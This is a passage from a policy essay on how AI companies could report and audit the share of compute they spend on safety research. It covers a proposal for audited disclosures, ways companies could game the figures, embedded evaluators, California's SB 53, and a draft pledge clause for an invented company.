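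Gan's model also leaves out creative accounting. The regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the shares, and the company has no aims of its own. Suppose instead that the regulator requires 14.8% for safety and the company relabels other work to make up 24% of the safety compute it reports. Chen and colleagues estimated that rate of relabelling for Chinese research. The real safety share is then 11.2%. By Gan's formula, learning runs 25% faster than at the start instead of 36% faster, so nearly a third of the extra learning is lost. Customers still give up the same amount of service. If the relabelled chips are really used for capabilities research, the dangerous stages also arrive sooner.

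## The 2026 proposal for audited compute disclosures

On 17 November 2026, Dean and Larsen set out how an AI company could count its compute and let an outsider check the count. They call this Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, a name Lifland had used a week earlier. Their main aim is to slow AI development. If companies agree to cut capabilities research, each needs to know that the others have done so. The same count also gives a figure for safety research. They published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

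### Counting the chip-hours

The company first keeps a database with an entry for every job on its chips. Each entry lists the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the owner. For a research job, the owner is an employee, and the entry also includes the code and datasets. In one invented entry, a user called mchen trains a model for 96,000 chip-hours. For a customer's request, the owner is an account, and the entry also includes the model, the amount of text and whether the company will later train on that text.

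The log also links each research job to the AI agent that started it, and to any jobs and agents that the job starts. Suppose an employee asks an agent to improve a data filter, and the agent launches 40 experiments overnight. The links let an auditor trace all 40 jobs back to the request, when they would otherwise have no obvious purpose.

A new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, so the company converts all chip hours to one unit, such as equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100. No single conversion ratio is correct, because compute can be measured in different ways. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI mentions operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and a new chip may be four times better than an old one on one measure but only twice as good on another. Suppose a company does its safety research on 100 old chips and its capabilities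 research on 100 new ones. Safety gets a third of the compute if each new chip counts as two old ones, and a fifth if it counts as four. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios. To redo the calculation, a reader would also need to know which work ran on which chips.

Software and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Finally, the company estimates its idle compute, including machines that have broken down. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million chip-hours in a fortnight. If its log adds up to 31.2 million, the remaining 7% should be idle. But if the company calls whatever is left over "idle", any job left out of the log will be counted as idle time. An auditor would want separate evidence, such as electricity bills, because a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one.

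### The example disclosure

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their figures every two weeks. They give two invented disclosures, one for a company working at full speed and one for the same company after it has cut capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Full speed | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
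| Safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The proposal counts customer use that feeds back into training as capabilities compute, which brings the capabilities total to 66% at full speed and 20% after the cut. Serving customers also produces training data if the company trains on their conversations or on paraphrases of them. Without a separate line for this use, a company could produce training data and report the compute as customer service.

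At full speed, the 4% for other research is 5.9% of all research compute, close to Anthropic's 6%. The two figures may not cover the same work. Dean and Larsen use "non-capabilities R&D" as another name for safety research, but their definition requires only that the research do little for capabilities. A climate simulation that the company ran for a university would qualify, as would a huge test from which nobody learned anything.

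### Any effect on capabilities

Under Dean and Larsen's rule, work with any positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. That covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any use of the company's own models to help with these.

The rule makes relabelling harder because the company has to claim that a project does nothing for capabilities, which an auditor can disprove by finding the result in the code that trains the next model. A claim that the project is safety research would be much harder to disprove, since almost any AI project helps safety a little.

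Dean and Larsen use the strict wording, "any positive" effect, in one place, but write "minimal" effects in another and no "significant" effects in a third. A team might build a detector for lies in a model's answers, which the training team later uses to remove bad training examples, making the next model very slightly better. The detector would count as capabilities work under "any" but probably not under the other two wordings. A company under a cap would pick the loosest one.

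The 2026 proposal argues that the exact definition of the capabilities category matters little, as long as a company can't do research outside it that greatly advances capabilities. That is reasonable if the aim is to slow things down, because misfiling a few harmless projects won't speed anything up. It works less well for measuring safety research. A company that put a quarter of its chips into dual-purpose safety work could truthfully report a safety share of 4%, so the figure is best read as a minimum, and only if the safety category contains no padding.

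The rule would also help a regulator that wants to fix a safety share in advance. Gan's result that this has little downside depends on safety work not advancing capabilities, and a safety category that excludes dual-purpose work comes closer to meeting that condition.

### Thirty projects chosen at random

Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category. The company would choose them at random, in proportion to compute, so a project that used twice as many chip-hours would be twice as likely to be chosen.

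Suppose 24% of the compute in that category belonged under capabilities, the same rate as in Chinese research. A sample of 30 projects would then include about seven mislabelled ones on average, and the chance of it including none would be less than one in 3,000. If only 1% of the compute were mislabelled, a single sample would miss it about three times out of four. But with a fresh sample every two weeks, the chance of missing it all year is well under one in a thousand.

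One sample is too small to measure the rate of mislabelling precisely. If the true rate were 24%, a sample would usually contain between three and twelve mislabelled projects. A year of samples would be enough to estimate the rate to within about three percentage points.

All of this assumes that somebody would recognise a mislabelled project. HMRC's 500 random claims were revealing because officers audited each one in full, whereas the public would see only a company's description of its projects. One of Dean and Larsen's invented log entries lists code called "evals.py" and a dataset called "rl-envs-v2". The first name suggests a test of a model and the second a set of practice tasks for training one, so a reader could not tell which kind of job it was. Still, employees of rival companies would also read the descriptions, and they know what capabilities research looks like.

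The sample also leaves out a lot of chips. It covers only one category, which accounts for 4% of compute in the example, and only jobs that were logged.

### How a company could cheat

Dean and Larsen's diagram marks seven attacks on the system, five before the data reach the database and two where the company sorts the jobs. They worry most about two kinds of misreporting, which can happen even if nobody intends to lie.

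- The company can use compute that it doesn't count as its own. Lifland gives two examples: a company's publicly sold models could do AI research outside, with the results then smuggled back in, or its researchers could use a competitor's models.
- The company can misclassify capabilities research. A manager whose project sits near the boundary has every reason to see it as harmless, particularly if the capabilities budget is full.

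They recommend that each disclosure state that the company is doing neither, so that a company doing either would have to make a false statement rather than stay silent. They also list risks that no wording would remove, such as executives who lie and staff who conspire without the leadership's knowledge. But they expect that chief executives and boards would check their own companies more carefully if they had to put their names to the figures.

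The proposal acknowledges that its basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company gains little by distorting its allocation if it only has to publish it, but could gain far more if it has to cut capabilities research from 66% to 20% while its rivals may be cheating.

### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. The match with Anthropic's 6% is a coincidence. Their estimate is a forecast for a system they still hope others will help make workable, so no auditor has measured an error rate.

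Lifland says an auditor must establish that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and that there is no compute they can't see. Random checks can measure mistakes in the visible compute if auditors agree on what counts as capabilities work, but they can't sample hidden compute. To rule that out, the auditor has to start from a complete list of the company's chips, which would have to be drawn up from purchase records, rental contracts and power use. If the list is missing a data centre, the error could be far above 6%, and the auditor couldn't tell from the log.

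HMRC's experience suggests how hard 6% would be to achieve. Its latest measured rate was still slightly above that, even after the new forms and extra staff, and its random audits had shown that an earlier, much lower estimate was wrong. An AI auditor would have fewer companies to watch than a tax office and could look at each far more closely, but it would face richer and more skilful opponents.

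The 6% error could be measured against the company's total compute or against each reported figure. If it means six points of total compute, the disclosures are accurate enough to check a large cut, since an error that size could not make 66% look like 20%. They are less useful for enforcing a 15% cap, because a company that reported exactly 15% might really be at 21%, which is 40% over the limit. They are useless for checking a safety share of 4%, because the error would be larger than the share itself. If it means 6% of each reported figure, the 4% could be off by only about a quarter of a point. A company that was cheating would not spread its errors evenly across the categories, so the first reading is the safer one to plan for.

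### Evaluators inside the company

The auditor would need extensive access, and in September 2026 Anthropic offered something close to that. Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first such partner, a consultancy. Accenture's work will include testing models and safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. The announcement does not list a compute audit, although evaluators with employee-like access could presumably carry one out. Anthropic admitted that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

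In October, Anthropic gave similar access to METR, which will publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

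Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The objection about authority is the most serious. Eurostat's right to inspect national accounts comes from a regulation, so a government can't revoke it. Social ties matter less for a compute audit than for a judgement about risk, because a second auditor could recompute the total from the same log.

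The industry's wider promise is looser. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company could keep that promise by hiring specialists who test its finished models but never see its compute logs.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

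METR's work at Anthropic that autumn is the closest thing to a trial run of audited compute disclosures. METR was trying to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data it received included training compute in each area of the work. Anthropic has therefore once shown outsiders much the same records that an auditor of compute allocation would start with, although it could decline individual requests.

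Publishing was harder because Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could reveal that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

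*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

Even so, METR's access revealed details missing from Anthropic's public documents. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording mattered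 because a doubling is Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately described an estimate of 1.97, but it emphasized that the figure was below the threshold rather than how close it was, much as a bank or finance ministry might do by rounding. An auditor who compared only the public sentence with the central estimate would have passed it. If a government set a minimum safety share, companies would have an incentive to report their shares in the same way.

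### Checking the total from outside

Epoch AI's estimates of companies' computing power could serve as a check on the total. They come from sources such as the electrical capacity of data centres, so leaving a data centre out of a company's log would not remove it from Epoch AI's figure.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, or about 570 million chip-hours per fortnight. If OpenAI had published a log totalling 300 million, it would have had to explain the other 270 million. A log totalling 500 million would not have looked suspicious, because the estimates are too rough to show a gap of that size. The check can therefore detect a company that hides half of its chips but not one that hides a tenth, and the entire safety share might be smaller than a tenth.

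It also works only if companies publish the total in chip-hours as well as the percentages. Dean and Larsen ask for the allocation, the method, the conversion ratios and an error estimate, but their example gives only percentages.

Readers can use a company's accounts to check its reported share of compute going to customers. If Anthropic reported 51%, they could compare that with Gan's much lower estimate from the prospectus and ask which document was wrong. The comparison is rough, because spending and chip-hours can differ and some customers don't pay, but a financial auditor has already checked the accounts.

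These checks can show how much compute there is and who bought it, but not what the researchers did with their share. More direct technical checks exist mainly as research projects. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that tools for verifying workloads under an international treaty are not ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

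### What California's SB 53 would add

OpenAI announced its 20% promise on a web page, and no law set out the consequences of misstating its progress. Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to go through a channel with penalties for misreporting, and they suggest starting with SB 53, the California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about that risk or about whether they are following the framework. If a company committed in its framework to publishing its compute allocation every two weeks, a false figure would arguably be a false statement about compliance, and California's attorney general could sue. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, which could matter as much as the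 penalty. Authorities learned from an insider that DWS analysts were ignoring the firm's ESG policy.

The penalty is small, at up to $1 million per violation, or about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its mid-2026 rate. The law also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption would not cover a hidden data centre, but it probably would cover a lie detector that turned out to be useful for training, so the law would be weakest against work that is easy to relabel.

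A company could also redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, but it would have to describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allowed and keep the full text for five years. This resembles METR's arrangement with Anthropic, except that the law would require it.

Dean and Larsen treat SB 53 as a first step and would move the figures into financial disclosures, or into a regulation with stronger penalties, as soon as possible.

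### Secrecy, cost, privacy and honest disagreement

Anthropic says it can't publicly share compute and training information because it is commercially sensitive. A rival might infer a company's research priorities from how it divides its chips. The example disclosure is much less detailed, with six percentages and no breakdown of the capabilities line, and Anthropic has already published two such percentages. The 30 project descriptions would reveal more, but a project whose description would help a rival build a better model probably belongs under capabilities and shouldn't be in the sample.

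If companies still refused, Lifland would accept verification without publication. An auditor could confirm to a regulator or to rival companies that a limit had been kept, which would be enough to police a slowdown. The public would get an assurance but no number, as the five senators did in OpenAI's reply.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up independent evaluation. Anthropic's $200 million a year is about half a percent of what it was spending on compute in the summer of 2026, and it covers far more than a compute audit. OpenAI already tracks how much compute its researchers use each day. A small developer might find the same system ruinous, as some genuine British researchers apparently found HMRC's forms. Dean and Larsen therefore also discuss limiting the rules to frontier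 companies.

A separate problem is that if the company pays the auditor, it can choose an agreeable one. An evaluator with a billion-dollar AI evaluation business may also not want to offend its best client.

Privacy affects the log more directly, because some business customers have contracts under which the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the answers. For these customers, the log would record the account, model, chip-hours and amount of text, but no transcript. An auditor could see that an account had used 10,000 chip-hours without knowing what for. A company could hide research by running it through such an account, and Dean and Larsen devote an appendix to classifying this compute. Payment records would help auditors spot the deception, because a real customer has a contract and pays invoices from its own bank account.

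Even with full access, auditors can honestly disagree about how to classify a project. Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure list the likely mistakes and the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. If auditors also gave the same 30 projects to two teams working independently, they could publish how often the teams disagreed. Disagreement on one project would make the 6% estimate believable, but disagreement on ten would mean a company could change its reported safety share substantially without lying.

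## Which reporting definitions resist gaming

Auditors disagree less when a definition leaves them less to judge. The table sets the seven cases side by side.

| Case | Author of the definition | Reporter | Verifier | Penalty | Main manoeuvre | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's 2% | NATO | Defence ministries | NATO itself | Embarrassment | Counting police, coast guards and pensions | Large, though Russia's invasion explains much of it |
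| EU's 3% deficit limit | EU governments and Eurostat | National governments | Eurostat, with power to inspect since 2010 | Small fines for misreporting, none for overspending | One-off receipts, borrowing outside the deficit | Large before the euro, doubtful since |
| Research tax breaks | Tax authorities | Companies | Tax auditors | Loss of the tax break | Booking ordinary costs as research | Some, with about a quarter of reported research in China relabelled |
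| Green ratios | EU bodies, or bond issuers for their own targets | Banks, funds, companies | Auditors and supervisors | Lost investors, slightly higher interest | New denominators, new fund names, easy targets | Modest and hard to attribute |
| OpenAI's 20% | OpenAI | Nobody so far | Nobody | None | A wider category and no figure | Unknown; people close to the team say the chips never came |
| Anthropic's 6% | Anthropic | Anthropic | Outside evaluators, planned | None, as there is no target | None visible | None to measure |
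| Audited disclosures | Dean and Larsen | AI companies | An outside auditor | At first, up to $1 million under SB 53 | Probably hidden compute and misfiled projects | Untested |

The last column depends on incentives as well as definitions. NATO's list leaves a lot to each government's judgement, yet defence spending rose steeply because Russia gave the members a reason to buy weapons. Governments cut their deficits hard when entry to the euro depended on it, and less urgently once they had joined. A tight definition mainly helps outsiders judge how much of a reported change to believe. As in the toy model, it produces more real change only when missing the target is worse for those bound by it than meeting it.

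### How AI companies differ from ministries and banks

Very few companies would have to report, because, as the United Nations brief on verification notes, only a small number have the computing power needed for frontier AI. An auditor could therefore inspect each one closely. But the auditor could not look for patterns across thousands of returns, as Chen and colleagues did in China, and would have to rely on evidence from inside each company.

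Those records are secret, and reassigning chips leaves few traces outside the company. Anthropic's prospectus, which Gan quotes, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. A company can move a chip from one category to another without a purchase or a contract. Italy's reclassification was easier to see from outside, because it added 25,000 soldiers to the count without any recruitment.

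Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A company that wanted to run research off the books would have many providers to rent chips from.

Total compute, the denominator here, grows much faster than the GDP used in deficit targets. In Gan's model, a company's compute doubles every six months, so keeping a constant 5% safety share means doubling the safety team's chips in that time. If the team can only use 50% more chips well, its share falls to 3.75%, even though nobody has cut its compute. A company with a fixed percentage to meet would miss its target just because it had grown, and would have a reason to relabel other compute as safety compute.

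AI companies have an advantage because machines record their work as it happens. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated the share of its research that AI does. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Its AI model Claude then studied how staff and agents had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the results. A defence ministry couldn't do this for its coast guard. Job logs are also created when the job runs, so a company can't compile them afterwards to meet a target, as British advisers did when they searched old accounts for research. But the company keeps the logs, and in this case its own model did the grading.

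### Rules for what counts

OpenAI was able to widen its category from superintelligence alignment to safety work across the company because it had written the definition itself. Chanel reportedly promised its bondholders an emissions cut it had already made. Someone other than the party reporting the number should therefore write the definition, though that doesn't guarantee a good one. Eurostat let France count the France Télécom payment as revenue although many of the statisticians it consulted objected, and NATO had its own reasons to welcome Italy's 2%. The EU's taxonomy was too strict, with paperwork requirements so demanding that clean factories scored zero. Whoever writes the definition needs to understand the work and gain nothing from a high or a low score.

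The numerator and denominator should cover the same organisations and machines. The old green asset ratio didn't do this, so Southbank could never have scored above 40%. Matching them isn't enough if the boundary can move, as it did when Austria took its motorway agency off the government's books.

Research compute can change as a share of an AI company's total compute even when nobody is trying to game a target. Gan collects estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. A safety team with a steady 4% of all compute would have had 5.3% of research compute in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Measuring safety compute as a share of all compute avoids this problem. Total compute is also the figure outsiders can check best, and using it means nobody has to decide which compute counts as research. The drawback is that rapid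 customer growth lowers the safety share even if the company's research hasn't changed.

A closed list of what counts is harder to stretch than a general description. NATO's list is nearly closed, but its row on police and coast guards admits anyone who could realistically deploy abroad, and Italy used that row to count its tax police. A list of restricted terms is easier to evade than a list of eligible spending, because anything left off it escapes the rule. ESMA listed the words that would oblige a fund to meet conditions, and many funds switched to words such as "Screened" that weren't on it. A safety pledge should therefore list the eligible work, so that anything left off doesn't count.

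Such a list goes out of date faster in research than in defence. The Frascati Manual uses tests instead of a list because nobody can predict what researchers will discover. Even if an outside author updated the list once a year, a new kind of safety research would not count until the next update.

Counting only spending that has happened stops the Marlows from entering ten years of hospital donations at once. It would also have exposed OpenAI's promise, since promised chips would have counted for nothing until somebody used them. But cash payments can mislead too, as France Télécom's did. Compute is best counted when a job runs, because a chip that a company has reserved for safety may sit idle, or be used for something else when a training run falls behind.

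### Rules for checking the figure

Checking a reported figure against a second, independent one reveals only the manoeuvres that affect the second. Debt figures revealed hidden borrowing but not the sale of an office building. No outside record helps determine whether an AI company's work counts as safety or capabilities.

Publishing every category helps more against relabelling. Chen and colleagues detected it because they could see office costs fall at the threshold where research rose. If a company publishes only its safety share, readers can't tell where an eight-point increase came from. If it also publishes its dual-purpose share, and that fell by eight points in the same quarter, readers can at least ask whether the company relabelled the work.

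Random audits find problems nobody suspected, as HMRC's did, but they can't find what is missing from the records. For example, a sample of Spain's recorded health bills would not have included Valencia's unrecorded ones.

Gan's model suggests that auditors should focus on whether safety work is dual-purpose, meaning that it also advances capabilities. In the worst case Gan tested with the baseline budget, where freed research chips can all serve customers, the chance of catastrophe is 5.9 percentage points higher under a regulator that fixes constant shares in advance than under a fully informed one. The gap disappears if the regulator knows in advance whether safety work is dual-purpose, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive doesn't reduce it.

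Requiring details of each project makes relabelling harder because somebody has to write down a claim that an expert can contradict. HMRC's form worked this way, though it probably put off some honest small companies. For the largest AI companies, the obstacle is secrecy rather than paperwork. Auditors could inspect the code and give short descriptions to the public, who would then have to trust the auditors.

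### Rules for time

A calendar quarter is long enough to smooth out most training runs and short enough to prevent a long delay. OpenAI's four-year period allowed it to leave nearly everything to the end, and Anthropic's single week was too short to be representative. The reports should cover every quarter, since a company that knows which week will count can schedule its safety experiments for that week.

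Definitions sometimes have to change, but changing them without restating past figures does damage, as happened with Italy's defence figure and the green asset ratio. Giving advance notice and reporting under both definitions for a period would let readers compare figures from before and after the change.

Anthropic (2026) does something similar with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It posts each version with a redline, a copy marked to show every wording change. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. A redline is enough for readers to follow changes to a written rule, but for a numeric commitment they also need the old number and the new one.

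Requiring advance notice of changes doesn't stop a company from weakening its promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a person who led the rewriting of the policy, says that Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that it had been easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A notice rule would at least have given critics time to object before the change took effect.

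There should be a narrow exception for emergencies. When OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, six months' notice would have been absurd. But it only needed to change how it used its chips, which it could have done immediately without changing what counted as safety research.

### Scoring companies that can inflate their score

Economists have studied this problem in credit scores, for example, which borrowers can improve by opening and closing accounts. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models someone who must make a judgment from a figure that the party being judged can inflate. Similarly, a regulator might inspect AI companies less often if they report a high safety share.

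Each company has an honest share, which it would report if nothing depended on the figure. It also has a gaming ability, which is how readily it pads. Leaving out a scaling constant, the model is

*reported share = honest share + weight × gaming ability*

The weight is how strongly the regulator's decision responds to the figure. In an invented example, Alder has an honest share of 10% and never pads, while Birch has an honest share of 4% and a gaming ability of 8 points. At a weight of 1, Birch reports 12% and looks better than Alder. At a weight of 0.5, Birch pads less because less depends on the figure. It reports a more accurate 8%, and the regulator ranks the two companies correctly.

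Frankel and Kartik prove that a regulator should commit to a lower weight than the one it would reach by adjusting for padding, seeing how companies react and adjusting again until the weight matches the data. In their illustration, a naive regulator uses a weight of 1, repeated adjustment leads to 0.7, and the best weight is about 0.6.

The size of the gain depends on how much companies differ. The next table assumes that they differ as much in gaming ability as in honest share, that the two are unrelated, and that the regulator always subtracts the average padding. The error is 1 if the regulator ignores the figures and treats every company as average.

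| How the regulator uses the figure | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trusts it fully | 1 | 1.00 |
| Adjusts until the weight fits the data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to using it less | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Trusting the figure fully is as bad as ignoring it. Committing to the lower weight gains a little more than adjusting, because a slightly smaller weight barely reduces how well the regulator can read the reports but leads every company to pad less. This commitment is hard to keep because once companies pad less, the data justify a weight of 0.74, and the regulator will feel that it is wasting good information. Competing investors can't commit to a lower weight at all. Frankel and Kartik observe that a bank that underuses credit data only puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks.

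Padding does damage because companies pad by different amounts. If they all padded by the same amount, the regulator could subtract it. An outside definition that leaves every company the same room to pad therefore makes them easier to compare, even if it doesn't stop the padding.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) finds that when the stakes are higher, a figure reveals more about the ability to game it and less about honest behaviour. Showing the figure to more observers can also make it less informative to those who already had it. A safety share that only a regulator sees may therefore be more accurate than one that also affects a company's stock price. This supports Lifland's fallback of verifying the figure without publishing it.

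In the model, padding produces nothing useful and the regulator wants only accuracy. But a pledge is also supposed to change what companies do, and putting less weight on the reported figure weakens the incentive to do real research as well as the incentive to pad. The advice therefore works better for a figure used to judge companies than for a minimum they have to meet.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how to reward people who have several tasks. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which tests don't measure. The paper shows that the reward for any one task should be weaker when the tasks that compete with it are harder to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best even when one task has a good measure. An AI company's safety-only experiments are fairly easy to count, but the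 care it takes in training its main models is not. A large reward for the experiments could draw its best safety researchers away from the training team.

They also recommend restricting the competing activity instead of rewarding the desired one. They think this explains why a salesperson on commission gets more freedom during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. For AI, it is an argument for capping capabilities research. Their other recommendation is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and to make one worker responsible for each task. A separate pool of safety-only compute with a named head would follow that advice. OpenAI's later version of its promise did the reverse by spreading the 20% across the whole company.

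### One company, five safety shares

Larkfield, an invented AI company, uses 100 units of compute in a quarter. Capabilities research takes 60, safety-only research 4, dual-purpose work 8, product safeguards 5 and serving customers 18. The remaining 5 are idle. Its research compute is 72 units, the sum of capabilities research, safety-only research and dual-purpose work.

| What Larkfield counts as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
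|---|---|---|
| Safety-only, dual-purpose and safeguards | Research compute | 17/72 = 23.6% |
| The same | Research compute plus safeguards | 17/77 = 22.1% |
| Safety-only and dual-purpose | Research compute | 12/72 = 16.7% |
| Safety-only | Research compute | 4/72 = 5.6% |
| Safety-only | All compute | 4/100 = 4% |

If Larkfield had promised 20% without defining it, it could announce that it had beaten its target. Under the strict definition of research compute, it would need another 10.4 units to reach 20%. The top row counts safeguards in the numerator but not the denominator, though correcting that lowers the figure by only 1.5 points. Most of the difference between the top row and the 5.6% comes from dual-purpose work, which adds 11.1 points, and safeguards, which add 6.9.

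### A draft clause

Suppose Larkfield wants a pledge that outsiders can believe. It could adopt this text, with a public regulator as the outside body:

1. In each calendar quarter of 2027 and 2028, Larkfield will use at least 6% of its compute for safety-only research.
2. Larkfield's compute means all chip-hours, busy or idle, on the chips it rents and on those it owns and does not rent out. Work it does through other companies' AI models also counts, at the auditor's estimate. Published ratios convert all hours to one type of chip, and Larkfield will not change them before 2029.
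3. Safety-only research means work on a list that the regulator publishes each year. Nothing else counts. If Larkfield uses a result to make a model more capable within a year, it will take those hours out and correct its earlier figures.
4. Hours count only once a job has run. Budgets and reservations do not count.
5. Each quarter Larkfield will publish its total hours and its hours for capabilities research, safety-only research, dual-purpose work, safeguards, customers and idle chips.
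6. An auditor whom the regulator chooses will check the total against purchase records, rental contracts and electricity bills. The auditor will also draw 30 safety-only projects at random, in proportion to their hours, and read the code.
7. Larkfield will give six months' notice of any change to these terms, and will then publish a year of figures under both the old and the new terms.
8. If Larkfield misses the 6%, it will publish the shortfall within 30 days and add one and a half times the missing hours to the next quarter's minimum.

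Under this clause, Larkfield scores 4% and has to find 2 more units. The rule on results that improve a model uses Dean and Larsen's any-capability-effect test. The last term sets the penalty in compute because SB 53's fine would be trivial for a company like Larkfield, though Larkfield could also put the clause in its SB 53 framework.

The clause's main drawback is that it excludes 8 units of dual-purpose work, twice as much as it counts. Some of that work may be the most useful safety research in the company, such as training a model to admit when it doesn't know something. Larkfield could also comply easily by taking the 2 units from dual-purpose work. Its counted safety compute would rise by half, from 4 units to 6, while total safety-related research stayed at 12. Readers would see the dual-purpose line fall from 8 to 6, but Larkfield would still have kept its pledge.

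The correction in the third term also has a perverse effect. If Larkfield's lie detector would improve its next model, using it would lower the company's safety score. A manager might hold back a good safety method for a year to keep the score up. But without the correction, any capabilities project could at first be listed as safety work.

Westover and Sheffield accept the same kind of error when they define capabilities work, because they think the boundary is too fuzzy to measure perfectly. Since both rules err in the same direction, one definition can serve for both a minimum on safety and a cap on capabilities. Larkfield could still publish its dual-purpose hours with no target attached. It would have little reason to inflate them, so it would probably report them fairly honestly.

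Growth makes the 6% clause much more demanding than it sounds. If Larkfield's compute quadruples each year, the 6% share grows from 6 units in the first quarter to about 68 in the last. The company would need to find good uses for about eleven times as many chips in under two years, or it would be tempted to fill the quota with useless tests.

### Whether to target inputs at all

A safety share measures chip use, which is only one ingredient of good research. According to IT之家, Anthropic warned that its own 6% share can't represent its whole safety effort, because safety research usually doesn't need the huge amounts of compute that training a frontier model does. Gan's model assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. A company could meet Larkfield's clause by running uninformative experiments and learn less than a company with a 2% share.

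Pledging a fixed amount of compute avoids some of these problems. There is no denominator to game, and a big training run can't push the safety team below its minimum. It also suits a field that is short of ideas rather than chips. But a fixed amount quickly becomes a smaller share of total compute as the total grows. If Larkfield promised 4 units a quarter, its share would be 1% after a year of fourfold growth. OpenAI's written promise was in effect a fixed amount. A schedule of rising amounts, fixed in advance, would be a reasonable compromise.

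*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes tying the share of compute spent on safety to model capability, as measured by Epoch AI's index, the ECI. Companies would have to reach 25% by the time a model scored 205, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear plants, where safety often takes 20% to 30% of capital costs. The 205 figure rests on a rough assumption that danger doubles every 5 points. The roughly seven doublings between 169 and 205 would raise the damage from the $3–6 billion that ptd attributes to the 2026 Binance hack to something like the $700 billion of the Chernobyl disaster.

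ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified. Nuclear plants also spend that money on known equipment for known accidents, so their percentage says little about how much research an unfamiliar danger needs. The trigger itself is a sensible idea, because the duty grows with the risk and not with the calendar. But 205 would be a notch, and a company with a model at 204 would have every reason to leave it there on paper. It could delay the test, or release a slightly weaker version and keep the stronger one for its own researchers.

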